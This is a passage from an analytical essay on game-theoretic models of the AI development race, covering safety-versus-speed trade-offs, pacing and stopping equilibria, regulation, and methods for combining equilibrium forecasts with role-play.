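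Regulation helps when the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, where developers end up working unsafely, which leaves them all worse off. Above 0.78, they work safely without regulation, so a rule changes nothing. Below 0.33, a rule does harm in the model's terms, because developers lose more from the delay than they would from the setbacks the rule prevents. With five developers, the upper boundary rises to 0.94, because one unsafe competitor can take the prize from all the others.

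The advice can reverse when the finish is far away. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so developers' earnings depend almost entirely on market income. If nobody monitors them, they earn more when all of them work unsafely than when all work safely, as long as the risk is below 0.5. But the strategy of starting safely and then copying the rival's last move does well enough to spread once the risk is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are therefore more cautious than is good for them. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging them to take more risks in this range, where closer monitoring would reduce welfare.

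"Welfare" in these results means the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one developer's disaster hurts its rivals, and the boundaries for a short race stayed the same. Neither version includes harm to people outside the race. A regulator who counted that harm would want safe work even at risks below 0.33, so the range in which regulation does harm would shrink and might disappear.

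Some of the predictions depend more on the copying rule than on the payoffs. If *p* is 0.7, a developer facing a safe rival gets 51 by working safely and about 46 by switching to unsafe work. Both developers working safely is therefore an equilibrium, and two developers who trusted each other could keep to it. The simulated population still ends up unsafe, because a developer that is unsure about its rival does better on average by working unsafely. An analyst who replaced copying with negotiation could predict a safe outcome from the same payoffs.

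In the repeated release game, the threat of retaliation was enough to keep two patient developers testing, but it does much less in a short race for a large prize, where an unsafe developer wins before retaliation can do it much harm. In the 2020 paper, Han and colleagues considered two other ways for careful developers to influence the race. They could punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or reward other safe developers by helping them go faster. Doing either would also slow the careful developers themselves. If the punishment is strong enough to stop the rival altogether, safe work spreads wherever it is better for both developers. But punishment can also suppress risk-taking that would have raised welfare, a drawback that rewards don't have.

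### The same resources, divided among more firms

The supply of computing power and talent is roughly fixed in the short run, so a new AI company takes some of its resources from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while resources put into safety lower the chance of "doom" but delay AGI's arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

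Suppose firms compete in a contest where each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm with no rivals can't improve its chance by going faster. If one of two equal firms increases its speed by 1 percent, its chance rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, a relative gain of about 0.5 percent. With five equal firms, the same increase raises the chance from 20 to 20.16 percent, a relative gain of 0.8 percent. Each firm therefore gets a larger proportional return on speed as the number of rivals grows, but it still has to take the resources for that speed from its own safety budget.

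Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the market exceeds a critical size, a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm values a safe victory at 100 and doom at −300, whoever causes it. If the winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing doom, winning has an expected value of 80 − 60, or 20. If competition raises the chance to 30 percent, that value falls to 70 − 90, or −20. But if a rival wins with the same 30 percent risk, the firm gains nothing from a safe victory and still faces the risk of doom, for an expected value of −90. The firm races because letting a rival win would be worse than winning. Such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

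*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the even bleaker result that a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. Every developer suffers the loss whoever deploys first, so the loss cancels out when a developer decides when to deploy. This result depends on the danger being the same whoever wins. In the numbers above, a firm whose win would carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would have a strong reason to take the −300 into account.

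The critical size also affects what a government should do about computing power. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety in markets with fewer competitors, because firms can spend more on safety as well as capability. A government that rationed chips without considering the number of firms might therefore make AI more dangerous. The three economists also think a cautious public AI project could help, as could a firm's credible promise to move slowly, since its rivals should then slow down too.

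*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much AI companies would slow down. It simulates three companies during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule made them all devote the same, jointly chosen share of their computing power to capability research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 percent. When only one company adopts that share, its rivals slow down too, but by less, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

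Gan then asks which assumption causes the racing. A company might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals to the prize, or because it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. But the result depends on which factor is removed first, and when Gan averages over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. In a milder version, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average is 44 percent. A comparable breakdown would be very hard to get from role-play, because researchers can't be sure that players told to care about winning but not about danger will do so.

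The 18 months, however, is an assumption. Gan took it and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the contest until the companies chose to race at that speed. No adjustment makes them choose a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months. Gan is open about the method, and the 69 months rests on one group's judgement about the 18. A more useful forecast is that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but leaves every company free to choose its speed.

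The results of adding competitors are largely similar across the four models. More teams make the race more dangerous in most of the cases in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, widen the range of risks at which Han and colleagues' developers need regulation, and raise the risk in both Bueno de Mesquita's and Gan's models. The main exception, also in *Racing to the Precipice*, occurs when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. The agreement is weaker evidence than four separate studies would normally provide, because all four models include a large prize for coming first.

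### What the models have in common

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the prize is the same size regardless of how the winner behaved, as long as its AI works. Real prizes may depend on conduct, as in Amodei's race to the top, which would reduce the gain from cutting corners. Coming second is also not always disastrous for a business. For example, OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 with GPT-5.2 and kept competing. A forecaster can represent this by assuming lower enmity, but the prediction is reassuring only when enmity is low.

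A finish line is harder to adjust for, because in Han and colleagues' model the distance to it determines whether a regulator should restrain developers or encourage them. Executives' public statements are some evidence of how near they think the finish is, though executives have reasons to exaggerate. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the most capable systems stayed dangerous for years, delay would look even better in Gan's model, because safety knowledge grows with time and companies that arrived later would have more of it when they faced the remaining danger.

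The models also treat payoffs and risks as known. Nobody has measured a developer's enmity, and the results are very sensitive to it. With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.6 means a 50 percent chance of disaster, while an enmity of 0.3 means complete safety. The results are also very sensitive to the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured either. In Han and colleagues' two-developer race, regulation would help at one of Gan's two catastrophe figures, 75 percent, and do harm at the other, 25 percent. The figures measure somewhat different things, but serious people disagree about the risk by at least that much. The models are therefore more believable when they predict the direction of a change, such as the effect of a merger or a new entrant, than when they predict a level of safety. Directions are also easier to check, since nobody outside a company can observe whether its safety level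 is 0.5.

Finally, the players in these models decide once or follow a simple rule. Armstrong's teams choose a single safety level, and Gan's companies keep the same research share for the whole takeoff. Han's developers are always safe, always unsafe or copy their rival's last move, so none of them reacts to its position in the race. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a version of this race chose unsafe work more often when they were behind. The models' players also couldn't postpone a training run partway through the race and wait to see who would follow, as Anthropic did in November 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that questions about what rivals can observe don't arise in a game like Armstrong's, and its own model lets firms see each other stop.

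## Equilibrium models in which rivals watch each other and can slow down

Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia University wrote two papers in 2026 about races between two firms that watch each other. Around the same time, several AI executives were saying they would slow down if their competitors did. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows a firm to slow down, pause or speed up at any time. *Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that stopping is permanent, and that the firm's rival may be slow to notice or may never respond.

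### A safety threshold that moves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, at a hazard rate *λ* that may grow with the firm's distance above it. The danger therefore continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

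Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability, at rate *α* when it runs at full speed, and falls as its rival's capability rises, at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if both advance equally. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would find it easier to hold back.

Racing means running at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, two firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, and the leader decides when to wait.

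Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by 8 percent (*α* = 0.08) and lowers its rival's by 4 percent (*β* = 0.04), so each firm's profit grows by 4 percent a year when both race. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm (*g* = 0.5) and that the firms discount future profit at 10 percent a year (*r* = 0.10).

With a discount rate *r*, a stream of profit growing at rate *n* is worth 1/(*r* − *n*) times its current yearly level. A constant hazard *λ* of a disaster that ends the stream acts like extra discounting and lowers this multiple to 1/(*r* + *λ* − *n*). If two firms start level on the threshold and pace along it, they face no hazard and their profits grow at 2 percent, so pacing is worth 1/0.08, or 12.5 years of current profit. If they race, their profits grow at 4 percent, but they stay above the threshold from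 then on and face the hazard.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1/0.07 = 14.3 | 12.5 | racing only |
| 3% a year | 1/0.09 = 11.1 | 12.5 | racing and pacing |
| 5% a year | 1/0.11 = 9.1 | 12.5 | pacing only |

Two cutoffs separate the three cases. When both firms slow from full speed to the speed of the threshold, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 2 percentage points here. If the hazard is below that, growth is worth more than safety, and either firm would break away from a pacing arrangement. The other cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, or 4 points. It applies to a firm that is ahead and slows down alone. Such a firm gives up more growth, because its rival's progress keeps eating into its profit. If the hazard is above 4 percent, even a short spell on the threshold is worth that sacrifice,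 so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. (Where the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.)

The table covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. Letting firms punish each other for past behaviour, as in the repeated release game, does not make pacing possible at any lower hazard, because pacing must still be worth at least as much as racing. So when two firms can see each other's capabilities immediately, they can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it. This avoids the dilemma of the original release game, where both wanted restraint but neither could risk it. At a hazard of 1 percent, the firms race because both prefer racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also disputes the usual comparison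 of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma.

Faster safety research favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, firms on the threshold give up less growth, so the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2 percent and racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 3 percent. A higher hazard also favours pacing, as the table shows, and so does patience when the hazard rises with distance. But if the hazard increases gradually from zero instead of jumping at the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms, because racing firms then get ahead of the research only slowly.

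Whether firms slow down also depends on how far safety lags at the start. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, at a hazard of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes less than about 2.6 years. If it takes longer, the lost growth and continuing danger outweigh the benefit of waiting, and both firms race forever even though they are following the pacing strategy. Someone who thinks safety research is already many years behind can therefore accept the model and still predict a race.

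### Why one firm can't choose pacing alone

At a hazard of 3 percent, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down. If a firm on the threshold leads by half a year's full-speed work and slows to the speed of the threshold, its rival catches up in a year. If the rival then paces too, slowing down is worth 12.3 years of current profit to the leader, compared with 11.1 for racing from the start. If the rival races on, slowing down is worth 11.0, because the leader has given up its lead for one safe year and has to start racing again.

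The leader slows down if it expects its rival to slow down too, and otherwise keeps racing. Either expectation can turn out to be correct. The follower also has a reason to race until it catches up. The longer that takes, the longer the leader has to wait, and a leader facing a long wait may decide not to.

A large lead makes restraint less likely in this example. If the leader is more than about four years of full-speed work ahead, it prefers to race forever rather than let its rival catch up. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large lead made the leader more careful, because the only prize was for finishing first and the leader could win it without hurrying. In this model, profits keep growing with every advance and fall as the rival gets closer, so a leader always has something to lose by waiting. The two models therefore give opposite predictions for a dominant AI company, at least at moderate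 risk. Which prediction is better depends on whether AI development ends with one company winning or keeps rewarding further advances.

### Hidden capabilities

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately, so if one speeds up, the other does too and no lead opens. But real companies use their AI models internally before releasing them. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a fixed deployment lag.

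A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can now race undetected for the length of the lag. With a lag of one year and *g* = 0.5, it gains a half-year lead before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but at the same top speed, so the gap never closes and the first firm earns higher profits until a disaster ends them.

The effect of the lag depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers above and a hazard of 3 percent, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag up to about eight years, far longer than any developer keeps a model to itself. Above 4 percent, they can sustain it at any lag. At 2.1 percent, just above the lower cutoff, pacing fails once the lag exceeds about eight months, even though both firms still prefer it, so hidden capabilities bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the firms only slightly prefer it. Joint racing remains an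 equilibrium in this version at every lag and every hazard.

The extension probably understates the temptation to cheat, because it assumes that a hidden model earns its owner nothing until deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a company can use such a model to automate research, and that the first company to do so gains compounding advantages. A secret lead could therefore grow while it was still secret. But a dangerous model can also do harm inside a company, and a firm that expected this would find cheating less attractive.

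Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. They suggest having an evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow a company's research from inside. Monitoring this research is much harder without the company's consent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates secret, internal systems as harder to monitor than released ones, and the methods it suggests for monitoring them include cyber espionage, human spies and whistleblowers.

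### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* models a different kind of restraint, in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops and then can't resume, perhaps because it has lost the staff and organisation it would need. Developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning money from what they have already built.

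A firm in this position compares the hazard with how fast its profit would grow if it advanced a little further while its rival stood still. It continues while profit growth is higher. Once the hazard is higher, it would like to stop, provided that its rival stops too. In January 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both publicly described that preference.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms observe each other perfectly and each knows the other is rational, the race can't go past the point where the hazard overtakes profit growth. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it, face the same comparison and stop too. The race also can't end before a monopolist would have stopped.

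In one of their examples, the value of the market to a firm grows at 30 percent a year with its own technology, while the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year. If the firms always split the market equally, both stop after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster by then. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, the race lasts between 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster is between 44 and 78 percent. (Fudenberg and Koh don't specify a unit of time, so the years are only an illustration.) The model does put an upper limit on the race, but in this example the chance of disaster can still be high, even when the firms are rational and have perfect information.

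Either the two firms both stop at the upper limit, or one gives up earlier and the other continues for a while before also stopping short of the limit. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this example, the firms stop together when market share depends only moderately on who is ahead, but one concedes early when the dependence is steep. So a company that drops out while its rival continues hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and the rival may still stop soon.

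These results depend on whether the technology stays dangerous after development stops. If it does, the firms face the existing danger whether they stop or not, so only the increase in the hazard counts against continuing. A severe but constant hazard would not stop the race. A higher level of background risk would even prolong it, because the firms would have less future profit to protect. A forecaster who uses *Racing to Ruin* first has to decide whether the main danger from AI comes from training new models or from having them around.

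### Slow detection and doubts about the rival

Until its rival notices, a firm that stops first loses profit to the rival's progress while its own technology stands still. The danger also continues, because the rival is still advancing. If firms take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, stopping first is never worthwhile, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh work this out for firms that discount at 10 percent. Profit grows at 50 percent a year with a firm's own technology and falls at 25 percent with its rival's. The hazard is 100 percent a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the next year of racing. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If firms notice sooner, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium, though each firm would still prefer the other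 to stop first. The race overshoots its upper limit roughly in proportion to the detection time. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for racing when the danger is this extreme and each firm knows that the other is sensible.

Doubt about the rival is a more serious problem. Suppose each firm may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", but a sane company that thought the risk was negligible would behave the same way. Each firm then has four options. It can stop at once, expecting a rational rival to do the same; keep going until it sees that its rival has stopped; stop first and hope the rival follows when it finds out; or never stop.

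The table gives the payoffs, in years of current profit, when the probability that the rival is rational is about 8 percent (odds of 0.09 to 1). The payoffs follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and the numbers in the example.

| Average time to notice a stop | Stop together | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
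| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When a firm needs 40 months to detect that its rival has stopped, stopping together is an equilibrium, because waiting that long for proof isn't worth the danger. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by stopping first. When detection takes 12 months, proof comes soon enough that each firm prefers to wait for it. But if both wait, neither stops, and since neither gains by stopping first, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. When detection takes 6 months, a rational rival would follow soon enough that a firm does better by stopping first if its rival would otherwise never stop.

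A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore make matters worse, even though a larger one would help. In this example, the harm occurs when the average detection time is between just under 7 months and about 28 months. A regulator that introduced yearly inspections might destroy a fragile understanding between two companies, while inspections every few weeks would help.

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. In the lowest, firms race forever in every equilibrium. In the middle zone, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. In the highest, every equilibrium involves some chance of stopping, but the guaranteed chance can be very low. In the 6-month row, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 90 percent. If each firm thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of being rational, the same formula would put the limit below 1 percent.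 If each put that chance below about 5 percent, no speed of detection would help. Two companies that want to stop might gain more from convincing each other that they take the risk seriously than from inspecting each other more often.

The two papers seem to give different advice about transparency, since in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. Much of the difference probably depends on whether stopping is permanent and whether firms have doubts about their rivals. A firm that can resume work if its rival fails to follow risks much less by going first, so it has less reason to wait for proof. A six-week delay like Anthropic's is closer to this case than to a permanent exit. But Fudenberg and Koh don't combine temporary pauses with doubts about the rival, so this explanation remains a guess.

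The models in both papers also have only two firms. The argument for an upper limit on the race still applies with more firms, but it is harder for a developer to trust all its rivals. If a developer has four rivals and gives each an independent 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 66 percent.

### Forecasting with two equilibria

At a hazard of 3 percent, the first model gives two forecasts: the chance of a disaster is zero if both firms pace along the threshold, and 26 percent within ten years if both race. Capabilities, profits and risks are identical in the two cases, so measuring them more accurately wouldn't help a forecaster choose between them. Some versions give more than two forecasts, because firms can also take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

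The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same difficulty as Fudenberg and Koh's model. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe player's chance of losing everything is between about 52 and 92 percent, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria. In a population whose members copy more successful members, the starting mix then determines the outcome. The game's payoffs imply that at a risk of 70 percent, the population moves towards safety if more than about 40 percent of its members start out safe. At a risk of 60 percent, about 68 percent must start out safe.

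Game theorists have proposed rules for choosing among equilibria. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses game theory to rank AI models, calls this choice a longstanding challenge and uses risk dominance, a criterion by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is least risky for players who are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, this means making the choice that does better against a rival equally likely to make either one, which is the rule Han and colleagues' copying developers end up following. In the race game, it selects safety when the risk is 70 percent and unsafe work when the risk is 60 percent.

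The rule doesn't always favor one option. In the version of the release game where releasing early against a cautious rival has a payoff of 2, testing and releasing early both have an average payoff of 1.5. The rule also assumes that a chief executive initially has no idea what a rival will do, which is hardly true of people who have worked together, hired each other's staff and read each other's essays.

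Fudenberg and Koh instead look for statements that hold in every equilibrium. They put an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date, provided that firms are impatient enough and safety advances more than half as fast as a racing firm. A firm can always guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's own wish to avoid a disaster, so no equilibrium can be dangerous enough to give it less. *Racing to Ruin* also finds that slow detection can make racing forever an equilibrium. But it notes that this is the "worst" equilibrium and that others, in which both firms stop, still exist, so the result does not predict that secrecy will cause a race.

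These models can also forecast that some outcomes will become possible or impossible. Racing stops being an equilibrium if safety research speeds up enough, and pacing stops being one if capabilities stay hidden for too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) similarly finds that two governments can sustain an agreement if each gains more from it than it loses to the monitoring needed to deter cheating, though racing remains an equilibrium too. These forecasts don't cover changes within the middle range, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, such as a rise in the first model's hazard from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

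A modeller can reply that a model with two equilibria may be correct. Companies with the same incentives might race in one year and hold back in another because their expectations have changed, and a model with only one equilibrium would be wrong about one of those years. The modeller can also use the model to calculate how strong the expectation has to be. Suppose the leader has half a year's lead and is unsure whether its rival will pace after catching up. At a hazard of 2.5 percent, the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 25 percent chance that the rival will pace. That threshold falls to 8 percent at a hazard of 3 percent, and to 3 percent at a hazard of 3.5 percent.

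This is a good reply, and it replaces an unanswerable question with a smaller one. But the forecaster still needs to know how likely one company's leaders think it is that another's will follow them, and can't get that probability from the payoffs.

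## The case for correcting or combining the two methods

The simplest argument for using both methods is that a forecaster who can't derive company leaders' expectations from the payoffs could at least ask people playing those leaders. On this view, an equilibrium is a first approximation that a forecaster should correct with observed behaviour, and role-play supplies those expectations along with options nobody had listed. Experimental economists developed methods for correcting equilibrium predictions. They have watched people depart from equilibrium in laboratories for decades, and many of them still find the theory useful.

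### Better choices are likelier, not certain

In the original release game, releasing early is worth 1 more than testing longer, whatever the rival does. The equilibrium forecast is therefore that both developers will certainly release early, and a single developer that tests longer refutes it. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a softer version, quantal response equilibrium, in which each party makes better choices more often than worse ones, but not always the best one, and correctly expects its rival to do the same. Departures from the best choice may be mistakes, or they may reflect considerations the analyst can't observe. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) call the second explanation the more common view in economics. It is probably also the better explanation for a company with a worried head of safety.

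In the usual version, the chance that a developer releases early is 1/(1 + exp(−*k* × gap)). The gap is the payoff from releasing early minus the payoff from testing, and *k* measures how sensitive the developer is to payoffs. Here the gap is 1, so the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−*k*)).

| Sensitivity *k* | One developer releases | Both release | Exactly one releases | Both test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
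| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 53% | 39% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |

As *k* grows, the chance of release approaches 100 percent and the forecast approaches the ordinary equilibrium. At any finite *k*, the forecast gives every outcome some probability, so it can be partly right. But it now depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, so doubling every payoff in the release game has the same effect as doubling *k*.

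Goeree and colleagues apply the formula to a prisoner's dilemma in which players cooperated 20 to 25 percent of the time after some practice. With *k* at 0.4, it predicts about 22 percent. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because some value of *k* will reproduce any cooperation rate below one half in such a game. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only if the errors may favour one option over another. Otherwise, a worse choice can never be more likely than a better one. If a forecaster saw developers test longer in 60 percent of comparable cases, no value of *k* would make the release game fit, and the forecaster would have to conclude that the payoffs were wrong.

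Quantal response equilibrium does better where one party's errors affect what the other should do. In one experiment, two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, while the other had to match the lower price and sold 0.8. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both charge 60. The sellers charged 121 on average. Quantal response equilibrium predicted 128, using a sensitivity that the experimenters had estimated from a different game. It predicts prices well above 60 because a seller who expects its rival to charge somewhat more than 60 has a reason to charge more too, and these adjustments build on each other.

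It also changes the argument that cooperation unravels when both sides know which round is the last. McKelvey and Palfrey tested that argument with a game in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. Backward reasoning implies that the first player should take at once. In the four-turn version, only 7 percent did, and the rate rose to 38, 64 and 75 percent at the later turns. The fitted theory gives 16, 27, 37 and 69 percent, which is much too low at the third turn but also rises at each turn. If developers behave like these players, a known end point would endanger joint testing mainly as they approached it.

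Adding noise does not generally determine which of two equilibria will occur. In one version of the release game, an early release against a cautious rival is worth only 2, so "both test" and "both release" are both equilibria. With *k* at 3, the formula still has two stable solutions, in which each developer tests 93 percent or 7 percent of the time. With *k* below 2, the only solution is 50 percent, which favors neither equilibrium. Noise can select one equilibrium if the payoffs favor it. If an early release against a cautious rival is worth 1.5 instead of 2 and *k* is 1.5, the solution in which developers usually release early disappears, and each developer tests about 84 percent of the time.

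### Thinking a few steps ahead

Quantal response equilibrium still assumes that each party's expectations about the other are right. Level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps of reasoning, drops that assumption. A level-0 player does something simple or habitual, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1. The theory is most distinctive when the best choice changes with each step. Suppose two developers both plan to launch on day 60, and each would like to launch a week before the other. Level 0 keeps to day 60, level 1 launches on day 53 and level 2 on day 46. In equilibrium both launch as early as they can, since any later date gives the rival a reason to go a week earlier. If executives reason only one or two steps, they will launch a week or two ahead of plan.

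Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* that people's first responses to a game often depart systematically from equilibrium, and that level-k models often predict those responses better than equilibrium does. But Crawford (2008) says in *Minicourse on "Level-k Thinking"* that people tend to converge on equilibrium with practice at similar games. Developers have had plenty of practice at launching competing products and almost none at pausing together, so equilibrium is a more plausible guide to their product launches than to a joint pause.

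In the original release game, level-k adds little because every level above 0 releases. In the version with two equilibria, it makes a definite prediction, but that prediction depends on whether level 0 tests or releases, because every higher level does the same. The payoffs don't determine level 0's choice, but a few role-play sessions might show what players assume a rival will do by default.

### What a theory is worth in observations

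Any theory of behaviour is wrong in some detail, and enough data will reject it. Ido Erev, Alvin Roth, Robert Slonim and Greg Barron asked how useful a wrong theory can be. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how two people will play a game and can either use the theory or watch other pairs play first. The theory's usefulness is the number of pairs the forecaster would have to watch to predict equally well. Erev and colleagues called this number predictive value in *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models* (2002) and renamed it the equivalent number of observations, or ENO, in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (2007).

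Let *S*² be the variance between pairs playing the same game, and *M* the theory's average squared error when it predicts a new pair. The average of *m* earlier pairs also misses a new pair, with an expected squared error of *S*² + *S*²/*m*. The two errors are equal when

*m* = *S*²/(*M* − *S*²),

and that value of *m* is the ENO.

Erev and colleagues generated games at random so that nobody could choose ones that suited a favourite theory. The games were constant-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and each pair played a single game 500 times. For the first 100 rounds, *S*² was 0.032 and equilibrium's *M* was 0.075, so equilibrium was worth 0.74 of a pair, making it less informative than watching one pair play. By the last 100 rounds, its value had risen to 1.36 pairs. A simple learning model, in which players repeat choices that have worked well, was worth about 37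 pairs in the first 100 rounds, even though the researchers had set its parameters on different games.

A forecaster can also use the equivalent number of observations (ENO) to weight theory against data. With *m* observations, the theory's weight is ENO/(ENO + *m*). After nine pairs, equilibrium would get 8 percent of the weight for the early rounds and the learning model 80 percent, if each were combined with the data separately. Azriel and Rinott (2015), in *Measuring the usefulness of statistical models*, make the related point that a simple model helps most when data are scarce, as they usually are for AI developers.

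Suppose an analyst's model gives a 73 percent chance of early release, and players choose early release in four of ten role-play sessions. If the model counts as much as three sessions, its weight is 3/13 and the combined forecast is about 48 percent. This calculation treats the sessions as observations of the thing being predicted. Erev and colleagues used pairs of people to predict other pairs of people, but a role-play uses students to predict a company, and any error that comes from having students play executives will be the same in every session. A thousand sessions would reduce the model's weight almost to zero without reducing that error. The weight on role-play should therefore stop rising well before a thousand sessions, and only a record of role-plays compared with real decisions could show where.

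Averaging the two methods' forecasts may not improve accuracy much. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, puts the usual reduction in error from combining forecasts at about 12 percent, while role-play roughly halved the error of unaided judgement in Green's experiments. If one method is that much better, averaging it with a worse one could increase the error. Green notes that Erev and colleagues, like another commentator on his 2002 study, thought some conflicts might suit game theorists better. If so, the weights should also vary from case to case. The stronger argument for combining the methods is that each can answer questions the other can't.

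### Role-play, then a model, then role-play again

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether developer B will test longer if developer A publicly delays a launch by six weeks. The forecaster first runs a handful of role-plays with no printed list of decisions, to find options such as a restricted release or a private call to the regulator, and to learn what the players want. Armstrong thinks game theory might also help to find options, but he expects brainstorming to work better. After each session, every player ranks the possible outcomes for their own company and explains the ranking. Game theorists admit that they need help with this. Green (2002) cites Barry Nalebuff and Adam Brandenburger on how important and difficult it is to appreciate other parties' perceptions.

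The analyst then builds a payoff table from the rankings and changes the numbers one at a time. In the release game, only the two comparisons behind each developer's best responses affect the equilibria (4 against 3 if the rival tests, and 1 against 0 if it releases). In a single round, the equilibria don't depend on how much better it is for both to test than for both to release, though public arguments about racing tend to focus on that difference. The forecaster then knows to research how many customers B would lose by launching six weeks late and whether they would come back.

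If the answers leave a single equilibrium by a wide margin, the forecaster can probably stop there. If they leave two, the next step is a second set of role-plays to see which one the companies reach. Ten groups might play the situation after A has made a public promise, and ten might play the same situation without the promise. Before the two companies meet, each player privately writes down the chance that the other side will hold back.

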